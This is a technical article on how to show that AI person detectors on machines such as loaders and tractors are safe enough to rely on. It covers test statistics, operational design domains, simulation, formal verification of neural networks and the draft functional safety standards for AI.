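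If people enter the zone behind a loader ten times an hour, a miss rate of 3.4 per cent would mean about one miss every three hours. Most detectors that pass are probably much better than this, but the test can't show it. More trials would help, but if no misses are allowed, they also make the test harder to pass. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 has a 92 per cent chance of passing 86 trials but only a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing 3,000 trials, a detector would have to miss no more than about one person in 28,000.

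### Why the trials are not independent

Trials in the same position share the background, the distance and the angle of the light. If the detector finds the person there in a vest, it will probably find them without one too. Statisticians correct for this with the formula

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. The 86 trials fall into 20 positions, or 4.3 per position on average. If the correlation were 0.5, they would be worth about 32 independent trials, and the upper bound would rise from 3.4 to about 9 per cent. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for person detectors, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

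The bound also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the encounters the machine will have at work. In GS-BAU-71, the tester chooses the positions. This can be better for finding faults, because difficult positions get more attention than they would by chance. But the result is then weak evidence of how a detector will perform on a real site, where people bend over, carry boards and walk through dust. The detector from the earlier dust example would pass the 86 trials in clear air 92 per cent of the time, although it misses about six people in 1,000 overall.

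Video makes it easy to overestimate the number of trials. If a detector missed nobody in ten minutes of video at ten frames a second, counting each of the 6,000 frames as a trial would give an upper bound of 0.05 per cent on the miss rate. But if the video shows ten people walking past, the number of trials is closer to ten, for which the formula gives a bound of 26 per cent.

Long tests outdoors have a milder form of the same problem. The German farm test stand described earlier collected more than 6,000 measurements per sensor over 250 days. If all the measurements were independent, a sensor that missed nothing would have an upper bound of 0.05 per cent on its miss rate. If each day's weather decided all of that day's results, there would be only 250 independent trials and the bound would be 1.2 per cent. The stand still provides much better evidence than one afternoon of testing, because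 250 days include combinations of fog, frost and low sun that no tester would think of. A test with a single dummy cannot provide similar variety in people, however long it runs.

### Three million hours

Machine safety engineers state failure rates per hour. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in T hours is exp(−λT). Setting this probability to 5 per cent gives T = 3/λ. PL d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this, a maker needs about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years for one machine running day and night. If one failure occurs, the maker needs about 4.7 million hours in total.

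A fleet of 1,000 loaders, each working 2,000 hours a year, would accumulate 3 million operating hours in 18 months. Manufacturers of electronic parts already have failure data on that scale, but the maker of a newly trained network does not.

Operating hours can also mislead, because a detector can miss a person only when one is present. Misses per hour equal encounters per hour multiplied by the miss rate per encounter. Suppose a driverless tractor meets one person every 200 hours. If a fleet of these tractors works 3 million hours without a miss, it has met about 15,000 people, so the upper bound on its miss rate is one in 5,000 encounters. If the maker sells the same detector for loaders that meet ten people an hour, the evidence is compatible with one miss every 500 hours.

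A claim of millions of safe hours is therefore hard to interpret unless the maker states how many people came near the machines. For the loader, the PL d limit corresponds to one miss in 10 million encounters, and showing this by testing alone would take 30 million encounters without a miss. No acceptance test can have that many trials, so makers have to combine testing with other evidence. Mathematical proof is one option, and the others all involve knowing more about the trials or using evidence from elsewhere.

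### Stating where the detector has to work

A precise ODD reduces the range of conditions that the trials have to represent. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for writing one for farm machines. The method adapts a road-vehicle model that describes a scene in six layers, from the ground and fixed structures to the weather and digital information. It adds a seventh layer for the work itself, because a cultivator turns stubble into bare soil as it drives, which changes the background behind a person.

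One method treats the operational design domain (ODD) as excluding anything it doesn't mention and including every variant of what it does mention, until somebody adds a limit. For example, "fields in Europe" includes steep fields unless the ODD limits the slope. Engineers then write short scenarios and compare them with the ODD. They add a limit wherever a scenario contains something the machine can't handle, and write a new scenario wherever part of the ODD has none.

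The paper demonstrates this with an imaginary tractor that cultivates stubble fields day or night when there is no rain or snow. A scenario in the foothills of the Alps leads the engineers to set a slope limit of 10 per cent, and one with a snow-covered field leads them to exclude snow and frozen ground. Later the engineers restrict the tractor to Germany, because collecting data for all conditions in Europe would be too complex. Each limit makes the testing more manageable but leaves the farmer with days on which the tractor can't work.

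The method can go wrong if the ODD excludes people the detector is bad at finding, because this only removes the misses from the statistics. In one scenario, a very tall person is half hidden by crop residue, and the engineers exclude people who are 2 m or taller because the imagined software might classify them as trees. An ODD can reasonably exclude conditions that the machine or its operator can recognise in time. A farmer can keep the tractor off snow and steep slopes, but can't stop a tall walker from crossing the field. GS-BAU-71 has a similar gap, since its test person is at most 1.90 m tall.

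Felske and colleagues call the comparison of scenarios with the ODD "verification". This comparison checks the description of operating conditions and can show, for example, that fog has been overlooked. It doesn't test the detector, so the maker still has to find out how many people the detector misses in fog.

### Covering the combinations

Situation coverage divides the conditions into a grid and records which cells the tests have covered. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) applies it to damaged or dirty cameras on cars. The paper lists 22 factors in five groups, including lens scratches, contaminants, low light and a displaced camera, and gives each factor two or three states. Removing combinations that make no sense leaves grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 cells.

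This is a position paper without test results, so it doesn't show that the method finds more faults. The idea of the grid doesn't depend on roads, though, and most of the factors also apply to a loader's camera. A loader maker would have to add some factors, such as dust in the air, which has no separate entry in the list.

The five grids have 252 cells in total. To show a miss rate below 5 per cent in each cell, a maker would need 59 trials per cell without a miss, or almost 15,000 altogether. That is expensive but possible. Covering every combination across the five groups, such as a scratched lens in low light with an unstable power supply, would mean testing about 81 million cells. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave for future work the question of which cells matter most.

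Each row of such a table becomes a requirement. For the loader, one requirement might be that the detector must find a walking person at 6.95 m with light scratches on the lens and a displaced camera. This is far more useful to a tester than "works in dirty conditions".

Covering a cell doesn't show how often its condition occurs, but a maker who knows the frequency can use it to decide where to run more trials. Suppose dust is in the air for 5 per cent of the working time. With 3,000 trials in clear air and 60 in dust, all without a miss, the 95 per cent upper bounds on the miss rate are 0.1 and 4.9 per cent. Weighted by working time, they give an overall bound of about 0.34 per cent, with at least 90 per cent confidence because both bounds have to hold. Another 240 trials in dust would reduce this to about 0.14 per cent, while 240 more in clear air would hardly change it.

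### Simulated people

A computer can simulate 3 million encounters in the time a tester needs for a few hundred, but the result applies only to computer-generated people. In the construction scenes described earlier, replacing one set of upright figures with another changed the detection rate by about 17 percentage points.

To use simulation as evidence of a miss rate, a maker has to show how well the simulator agrees with reality. One way is to carry out real trials and rebuild each one in the simulator. The real miss rate can't be higher than the simulated rate plus the share of trials in which the real and simulated results disagree. If the results agree in all of 300 independent pairs, that share could still be as high as 1 per cent. The bound on the real miss rate therefore can't fall below 1 per cent, however many encounters the maker simulates. 300 real trials without a miss would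 have given the same bound without the simulator.

Simulation is more useful for finding the combinations worth a real trial. In ISO 16001, ISO takes a similar position on systems that locate workers by radio tags. A maker can determine their performance by simulation but has to confirm the result with a test on each type of machine, because metal parts can block the signal.

### Counting earlier evidence

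An assessor usually knows something about a detector before the test, and Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the detector is good and misses one person in 1,000, and a 10 per cent chance that it is bad and misses one in 20. A good detector has a 96 per cent chance of completing 40 independent trials without a miss, and a bad one has a 13 per cent chance. After a pass, the chance that the detector is bad falls from 10 to about 1.5 per cent. A small test can therefore be quite informative, provided the assessor had good reasons for the first estimate.

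Earlier trials can also count directly. If the previous version of the detector went through 960 trials without a miss and the new one through 40, the upper bound on the miss rate for all 1,000 is 0.3 per cent. This assumes that the two versions miss people equally often. If the maker has retrained the network and the assessor therefore gives each old trial a tenth of the weight of a new one, the 960 old trials count as 96, which brings the total to 136 and raises the bound to 2.2 per cent.

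The result depends far more on that discount than on the 40 new trials, and there is no agreed way to choose it. A maker will tend to argue for a small discount. To check the claim, an outsider needs to see the discount and the reasons for it separately from the test results.

### Fleet data and software updates

Machines already at work encounter more people than any tester could arrange, in the real mixture of dust, clothing and posture. But it is hard to know when the detector missed someone. If the driver sees the worker and brakes, or the worker steps aside, there is no accident and nobody reports the miss, so a fleet without accidents may still have had thousands of misses.

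A maker can find some of the people its detector missed by saving the images whenever the driver brakes hard or a separate safety scanner stops the machine while the detector detects nobody. Staff then have to check whether each image shows a person. This costs money and raises questions about filming workers. The method also leaves out anyone whom both the driver and the scanner missed.

The software also changes while the data are being collected. If the maker of 1,000 loaders releases a retrained network every three months, each version works about 500,000 hours. If no failures occur, those hours show that the failure rate is below six per million hours, a bound six times the limit for PL d. Combining the hours from all versions is justified only if the updates have not introduced new misses.

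GS-BAU-71 requires the active software version to be identifiable, so an employer can at least check whether a machine runs the version that passed. Under the same document, when a maker modifies individual assemblies of a product that has already passed, DGUV Test examines only the differences. That works well for a new bracket or monitor, but retraining a network may change every parameter, and nobody can tell from the parameters which people the network will now miss. Repeating all the person trials would be safer and would take far less time than collecting new fleet data.

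Makers can keep part of the old evidence valid by running the new network on recordings from the fleet. Both versions process the same recordings, so the maker can count exactly how many people the old version found and the new one misses. This would reveal many new faults before the update reaches a site. For people the old version missed, the recordings help only if somebody has found and labelled them by hand.

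## Formal verification and its limits

To show by testing alone that the loader's detector meets the limit for PL d, its maker would need about 30 million encounters without a miss. Formal verification avoids counting encounters. It means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers, even if there are infinitely many. For networks that process images, the usual result is a robustness certificate:

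for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, the network's answer is correct

Here x is a single image, such as a photograph of a worker. xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is the largest change to any pixel that the certificate covers. A certificate for ε = 8/255 covers every way of making pixels lighter or darker by up to about 3 per cent of the scale, including any pattern an attacker could calculate.

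A proof of robustness offers more than unproven defences against deceptive patterns, which have only survived the attacks that somebody tried. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls it invalid to conclude that a model is robust because an attack has failed. Researchers call a network with such proofs "certified", but this is unrelated to a certificate from a testing company.

### Bounds on a two-neuron network

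Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to find such a proof. It replaces each number in the network with a range and calculates how the ranges change from layer to layer.

Consider a picture with only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, both 0.5, and let ε be 0.1. Each pixel can then be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The network has two neurons and calculates a person score s:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

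s = h₁ − h₂

The software reports a person if s is at least 0.75. For the original picture, s is 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. The lowest possible score therefore seems to be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is below the 0.75 needed for a proof.

But h₁ is 0.8 only when both pixels are 0.4, and then h₂ is 0. The interval method combined two worst cases that can't occur in the same picture. The true minimum is 0.8, so the network always detects the person.

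Current verifiers reduce this error by keeping formulas instead of plain ranges. Within the permitted range, h₂ is never more than 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. Inserting this gives

s ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.1 ≥ 0.7

This is better, but still below 0.75. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the score is exactly 2x₂. If x₁ is smaller, h₂ is 0 and the score is x₁ + x₂. The score is at least 0.8 in both cases, and together they cover every permitted picture, so the proof is complete.

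A verifier computes the ranges for each layer of a deep network from those of the previous layer, and each layer adds its own error. If every layer made the ranges 1.5 times wider than necessary, they would be about 58 times too wide after ten layers and 3,300 times after 20. Splitting neurons into separate cases can correct this, but 30 neurons with two cases each give over a billion combinations. Verifiers rarely need to check them all, because they stop splitting as soon as a bound is good enough. Still, *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* states that for some networks, any method that always reaches an answer needs time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

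### What current tools can prove

An annual competition tracks the progress of verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 25 sets of tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines formula bounds with splitting and runs on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the 2026 competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, which are permitted inputs that break the specification.

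The table shows its results on five of the sets.

| Task | Network or image | Permitted change | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice for aircraft | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | Ranges of flight data | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Object detection | 52 × 52 pixels | Not stated | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 32 × 56 pixels | For example 0.01 mm or 0.00025° | 93 | 6 | 1 |
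| Road signs | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels | 1 to 15 of 255 brightness steps | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| General photographs | 138 million parameters | From one pixel to all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that a proof is possible even for a large network. The difficulty of a proof also depends on the network's structure, how many pixels may change and by how much.

The object detector is a version of YOLOv2 with its main network replaced by a much smaller one. It produces 845 boxes per image, and a proof shows that at least one of them still contains the right object with a score above the threshold. In a 52-pixel-wide image from a loader's camera with a 90-degree view, a person 7 m away would be about 2 pixels wide and 6 pixels high. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on more robust detectors, concludes that formal verification is not yet applicable to large detection models. It cites work that certified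 a runway detector on image sections of 128 × 128 pixels.

Certified accuracy is a better measure of what these proofs are worth. *MRCert* (2026) defines it as the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the certificate holds. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks specially trained to make proofs easier. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, one network classified 83.5 per cent of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent at ε = 2/255. At ε = 8/255, the best network classified 57.2 per cent correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5 per cent. On somewhat larger images in 200 classes, the best certified accuracy was 28.4 per cent, at an ε of only 1/255. A detector for people might do better because it has fewer classes to distinguish, but its images are far larger.

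The verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or reported a counterexample without a valid input. One tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 tasks about a small vision transformer, while the winner found 123. ACT could be better at this kind of network, but it also gave ten incorrect results elsewhere. The organisers can mark a proof as wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the designers of this set had removed the images with easily found counterexamples. Two researchers had an AI coding assistant write Vibecheck in two months, and it came second with no errors that the competition could detect.

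Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round every result. In a competition's set of 50 tasks about cruise control, the winning tool reported 34 proofs and two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one task had both a proof and a counterexample. The competition penalised no one, probably because its rules accept a counterexample that breaks the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001. An assessor would have to check whether a proof applies to the arithmetic on the machine's own chip.

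### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids calculating bounds inside the network, so it also works with large ones. The software adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the network, repeats this many times and uses the most frequent answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p under the noise, no change smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can replace it with another. R is a distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixels. Φ is the normal distribution function. A normally distributed value stays below 2.33 standard deviations 99 per cent of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

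The formula works because changing the image by a distance d shifts the distribution of noisy images by d. In the worst case, this lowers the winning answer's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). As long as d is smaller than R, that probability stays above one half, so the answer stays the same.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. One pixel could change by more than half the scale and stay within R, but a much smaller change to every pixel can exceed it. If a cloud moves away from the sun and all 307,200 pixels of a 640 × 480 grey image become brighter by 0.01, the distance is 0.01 × √307,200 = 5.5, over nine times R. To stay within R, a uniform change would have to be below 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit camera can record.

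The network may well recognise a worker in the brighter image, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. Adding more noise would increase R, but reaching 5.5 at the same p would require a σ of about 2.4. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so that much noise would obscure the image.

Running the network on more noisy copies helps only a little. If 300 copies all give the same answer, the statistical bound used for acceptance tests gives a p of at least 0.99, with 95 per cent confidence. With 30,000 copies, this bound rises to 0.9999, but R rises only to 0.93. The certificate also holds only with 95 per cent confidence, so it is slightly weaker than a strict proof.

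*LipSSD* describes a version for object detectors that guarantees both the class and the position of a box. This version ran the network 2,000 times for each image. A loader's computer would have to run the network almost 6,700 times a second for a single camera to finish within the 0.3 s that DGUV Test allows for detecting a person.

### Certified defences against patches

An adversarial patch can completely change the pixels it covers, so guarantees for a small ε or a small R don't apply to it. Certified patch defences instead assume a limit on the patch's size and allow any content. According to *PatchDEMUX* (2025), their guarantees hold for all attacks within the stated limits, including later attacks adapted to the defence.

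One such defence, PatchCleanser, masks the image at one position at a time, using enough positions that at least one mask must hide the whole patch. If the network classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no patch of that size can change the final answer. When a patch is present, the network still classifies the image correctly under any pair that includes the mask hiding the patch. The software can therefore recognise a wrong answer under one mask, because the answer changes when it adds the mask that hides the patch.

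*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested a certified defence on German road signs, with patches covering 2.4 per cent of the image. The original defence certified only 1.7 per cent of the images with one network and 4.8 per cent with another, because the networks had not been trained on masked images. Training on masked images raised these figures to 53.5 and 60.0 per cent, but reduced accuracy on images without a patch by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The evaluation used only digital patches and 2,000 test images, each requiring 666 runs of the network.

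A road sign fills most of its picture, so a patch covering 2.4 per cent of the image is a small sticker. A person 7 m from a loader's camera with a 90-degree view covers only about 0.6 per cent of a 640 × 480 image. A patch of the size in the study would cover four times the person's area in the image, and a mask that hides the patch could also hide the person completely. Smaller masks would not solve the problem of deceptive workwear, because a mask that covers the shirt and trousers leaves little of the wearer to detect.

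*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* included two certified defences in its comparison and had to restrict the attacks to fit their assumptions about the number and size of patches. One of them, ObjectSeeker, lost little accuracy as patches were added, but the computation it needed rose exponentially. Two uncertified defences kept average precision above 80 with one, two or three patches and did better than the certified ones. A machine buyer might reasonably prefer the higher measured score, since deliberate patches are rare at most workplaces.

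### Turning, brightening and blurring

Everyday disturbances can change many pixels a lot, but in a regular way. If a camera turns by one degree, the angle alone determines how the whole picture changes. An ε large enough to include the turned picture would also include countless noise patterns that no camera movement could produce, and the bounds would be too loose to prove anything. It is therefore better to state and prove the property in terms of the angle.

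In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) bounded the values each pixel can take as a camera moves in three dimensions. They derived a formula for the pixel's value, calculated it at sample angles and bounded how fast it can change between them. For example, if a pixel's value can't change by more than 0.2 per degree, its value at any angle between 0 and 1 degree is within 0.1 of its value at the nearer of the two. A verifier can then pass these bounds through the network.

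The method is meant for mostly flat objects such as road signs and runways, because in other scenes a moving camera would reveal background missing from the original picture. This excludes most building sites. However, the formula still holds for any scene if the camera only rotates. It could therefore cover the slight tilt of a loader's camera on a loose bracket, but not the motion of a loader driving towards a person.

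The camera movements covered by proofs so far can be tiny. In the competition's indoor task, the best tools found proofs for 93 of 100 images, but only for movements such as a shift of 0.01 mm or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. At a distance of 10 m, that rotation moves the view by less than 0.05 mm, and a diesel engine shakes a camera far more than that.

Changes in brightness are easier to verify because they shift all pixels in the same direction. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) checked steering networks for brightness between 80 and 120 per cent of the original and for vertical motion blur, with each check taking less than a second. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) verified an Airbus prototype against three common image changes, but left simultaneous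 changes in brightness and contrast to future work. Brightness and contrast usually change together when a machine drives out of a shed into the sun.

To verify a detector against blur, a maker needs a mathematical model of how the sensor blurs a target. *veriFIRE* (2026) used such a model from the manufacturer of an industrial wildfire detector. The researchers trained a small network with four adjustable parameters to imitate the model and placed it in front of the detector. For each background picture, the verifier then searched for any permitted blur that would push the detector's response below its threshold. The proof is only as reliable as the blur model, but here the model came from the people who built the sensor.

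Verifying an object detector also requires choosing how to measure the box's accuracy, because a network can recognise a person and still put the box in the wrong place. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) extended interval bounds to the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If a 20-pixel-wide box is correct except that it may be up to 5 pixels too far left or right, the overlap is at least 15/25, or 0.6.

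However, overlap may not be the right requirement. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) also requires the box to enclose the whole runway, because a later step needs its corners. On a loader, a box that overlaps the true one well is still dangerous if it makes a worker seem 3 m further away, while a box that cuts off his arm is probably harmless.

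### A model of a whole robot

Proofs can also cover a machine and the people around it if engineers reduce both to a simple model. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot that treats strawberry plants in a polytunnel with ultraviolet light, which can injure people's eyes. The paper studies the moment when the robot changes rows and someone approaches from the side.

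The model has separate parts for the person, the robot and the detector. At every time step, the person may move between three zones: more than 7 m from the robot, 3 to 7 m away, and closer than 3 m. If the detector finds the person in either of the two outer zones, the robot pauses. Being within 3 m of the robot during a row change counts as an injury. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates the probability of an injury over all possible sequences of events.

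| Detector | Detection beyond 7 m | Detection at 3 to 7 m | Reported reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or broken | 0 | 0 | None |
| Normal | 0.4 | 0.7 | Factor of 10, "SIL 1" |
| High performance | 0.99 | 0.99 | Factor of 100, "SIL 2" |

Adam and colleagues also compared people determined to reach the robot with people aware of the risk, using awareness to represent the effect of better warnings. Greater awareness lowered the risk, but not to an acceptable level without a good detector.

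All the detection probabilities in the table are assumptions, and the results follow from them. In a simplified model with only one chance to detect the person, a detection probability of p reduces the risk by a factor of 1/(1 − p). The factor is 100 for p = 0.99, 10 for p = 0.9, and 4 for p = 0.75, which is roughly what the Fraunhofer IKS detector achieved on its deliberately difficult images. PRISM calculates the risk correctly for any value of p, but it can't determine the true value in a dusty tunnel.

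The model also treats misses at successive time steps as independent, which makes a normal detector look better than it may be.

The SIL ratings are also doubtful, because IEC 61508 equates a risk reduction factor of 100 with SIL 2 only for functions needed no more than about once a year. For functions needed more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. If the robot meets one person every 200 hours and misses one in 100, it misses someone every 20,000 hours on average, which is 50 times the maximum rate for SIL 2.

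The study is more useful for comparing designs, because the same assumptions apply to each. Engineers could also run the calculation backwards to find the detection probability they need and give that figure to the testers.

### What operators need to know

Proving in general that a machine will detect a worker kneeling in dust would require a definition of "person" in terms of pixels, which nobody can give. A robustness certificate avoids this problem because it applies to an image that a human has already labelled, and shows only that small changes to that image don't affect the answer. Kneeling changes the image far more than this. When a person 7 m away kneels, about 900 pixels that showed her upper body now show the background. If the background is 0.3 lighter, each of these pixels changes by nearly ten times 8/255, and the total Euclidean distance is 9, or about 15 times the smoothing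 radius of 0.58.

Dust needs a sensor model like the one for blur. For an even cloud, the maker could write

x′ = tx + (1 − t)d

where t is the share of light that gets through and d is the brightness of the dust. With only two unknowns, a verifier might be able to check every combination for one picture. But in real dust, t differs from one part of the picture to another. Without a model that someone has compared with real dust, the proof would apply only to imaginary clouds.

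A proof applies only to the exact parameters of one network, so it no longer holds when a software update changes them. The maker can run the verifier again without test people or machines, but this can take a lot of computing. In the certified training experiments that Ladner and colleagues describe, tasks that timed out after 1,000 seconds took up about 35 days of computing time. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) is part of research on reusing parts of earlier proofs.

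Even if verification succeeds again on the new network, it covers only small pixel changes to the stored images. If the edge of a dark jacket moves by one pixel against a pale wall, the pixels along the edge may change by 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, about 16 times the proven bound of 8/255. The next frame of the same video can therefore lie outside the proven range, and the new network could miss the worker in that frame despite passing every check on the stored images.

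Robustness proofs don't show how often a tractor will fail to stop in a season. A certified accuracy of 66 per cent means that the network's output was proved correct and robust for 66 per cent of the test images. The network may also be right on many of the others, without a proof. The 66 per cent figure applies to encounters in the field only if the test images are a fair sample of what the tractor will meet. Adam and colleagues calculate a probability of injury, but only after assuming how often the detector works. That rate has to come from trials or from machines at work.

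### Where proof works well

Defenders of formal verification can reply that these questions concern the hardest part of the machine. Proofs work much better when a program has few inputs and each is a physical quantity. The aircraft networks in the competition, for example, receive five numbers about the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can write the specification in those terms without sample images. Three tools settled all 186 tasks. The 47 counterexamples are also useful because each is a specific situation that the designers can examine.

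Another set of tasks concerned small networks that check whether a control system stays safe. Their specifications cover every state within set limits, rather than small regions around examples. Three tools settled all 12 tasks, proving the specification in six and finding counterexamples in the other six.

Machines have several parts of this kind. A small network might combine the distances from eight ultrasonic sensors, and a verifier could check that the network reports an obstacle whenever any distance is below 2 m. A runtime monitor that checks the brightness, contrast and blur of images has only three inputs, so its maker could prove that it raises an alarm for every combination outside the stated limits. The maker would still have to test whether those limits are the right ones.

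Braking logic is the clearest case, and it usually needs no neural network. With the delay and deceleration from the earlier stopping example, a machine moving at speed v needs 0.5v + v²/4 metres to stop. The specification can require a brake command at every speed up to 3 m/s whenever the measured distance is no more than that length. Ordinary verification tools can check this for all values, including combinations no tester would try. They can also show that the machine never restarts by itself after an emergency stop, or that the software can't get stuck. Adam and colleagues proved that the software can't get stuck in their model of the robot.

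Such proofs reduce testing, because the maker no longer needs trials with people to look for errors in the braking logic. They can also show exactly what the detector has to achieve. For the machine in the stopping example, the proof would start from the assumption that the detector reports a walking person while the person is still at least 6.95 m away. The trials then have to show how often that assumption is true.

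## Safety standards and the safety case

A tractor maker may have a proof of the braking logic, a few hundred trials with people and a monitor that detects dust. Someone still has to judge whether the tractor is safe enough to work without a driver. For ordinary control software, functional safety standards describe the evidence an assessor should see. These standards are based on the assumption that engineers wrote the software line by line, but a neural network's parameters are set by training.

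### Rules for software that people wrote

Under the braking rule from the previous section, a machine must brake whenever a person is within its stopping distance. Under IEC 61508-3, the software part of IEC 61508, engineers should trace this requirement back to the hazard behind it and forward to the design and the tests. Colleagues review the code against coding rules. Planned tests run every statement and branch of it, and try values just above and below each limit.

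ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, discusses each of these techniques. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and Germany followed with DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

| Technique | Braking program | Trained network, according to TR 5469 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing requirements | Each part of the code serves a stated requirement | Difficult, because nobody can list every kind of pedestrian, such as a person in a wheelchair |
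| Coding rules | Cover the whole program | Cover the supporting libraries, but are very difficult to apply to the model |
| Running every statement and branch | Exposes untested code | Possible, but less informative |
| Formal proof | Feasible | Hardly possible for the whole application |
| Certified tools | Available | Difficult for training, but available for running the finished network |
| Retesting after changes | Affected modules, sometimes the whole system | The same |

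The 100 per cent coverage in the third row can give false reassurance because a detector performs nearly the same multiplications on every picture. One photograph of an empty field can run almost every statement in the program without testing whether the detector recognises a kneeling worker. The network stores what it has learned in its parameters, and no reviewer can identify the ones that make it detect a person on the ground.

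Much of the standard applies to a network as it does to other software, including version control, interface tests, timing tests and probabilistic testing. For probabilistic testing, TR 5469 calls for a target probability and a systematically specified test set. A maker can therefore meet most of the requirements for the software around the network, but has to show separately how often the network misses people.

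### Usage levels and technology classes

According to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards don't cover AI, and some forbid it. The technical report proposes classifying AI by what it does and how far existing methods can deal with it. The examples below apply its usage levels to machines.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make decisions automatically | Network that alone stops a field tractor |
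| A2 | Part of the safety system, makes no such decisions | Network that checks a lens for mud |
| B1 and B2 | Used only during development | Program that searches for difficult test scenes |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect | Detector that slows a factory truck before its scanner has to stop it |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Network that counts pallets on a separate computer |

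AI belongs in Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing standards. It belongs in Class II if those standards cover only part of what is needed but additional methods can cover the rest. It belongs in Class III if no known methods reduce the risk enough. One product can contain components from different classes. The libraries that run a network may be Class I, while the deep learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

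The assessment of a person detector at level A1 depends on whether it is in Class II or III, and the technical report gives no miss rate or other figure for deciding between them. A fixed camera in a well-lit hall could be Class II, because its maker can describe and test most of what it will see. A loader's detector in dust seems closer to Class III, but competent assessors could disagree about either case.

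The classification also limits learning to the development phase at levels A1 to C, so a tractor whose detector keeps adjusting itself in the field would not fit these levels. The maker can retrain the network at the factory, but must then assess the change and repeat the affected tests.

### Requirements still in draft

A technical report contains information, not requirements, so a maker can't obtain a certificate of compliance with TR 5469. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, should change this. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because existing standards don't fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. The series will have one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project for Part 1, the document is for use with the applicable functional safety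 standards, so a loader maker would still need ISO 13849-1.

None of the three parts was finished by the summer of 2026. In late May, Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, listed them all as in progress, along with a third edition of IEC 61508. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, had closed on 11 April. At the end of June, the consultancy Reynolds & Moore (2026) was still offering an introduction based on a draft. No part appears to have come out since, so a maker who claims compliance in late 2026 can only be complying with a draft.

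Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the direction of the group's work in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*. He wrote that AI developers should have to deal with requirements management, configuration management and solid proof that a concept is valid. He thought anyone defending AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk, but he could also imagine having to explain one day why he had not used AI that would have prevented an accident.

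That direction would help with undocumented training data and untracked versions. The published summaries don't suggest that TS 22440 will set a maximum miss rate for people.

### Older guidance on AI and machinery

ISO/TR 22100-5, published in 2021, explains how to consider machine learning in a machine's risk assessment. According to ISO, it excludes safety-related control systems and sensors, and any machine whose learning software may act beyond specified limits. It could help the maker of a cutting machine that adjusts its own feed speed within a fixed range, but it does not cover the loader's detector.

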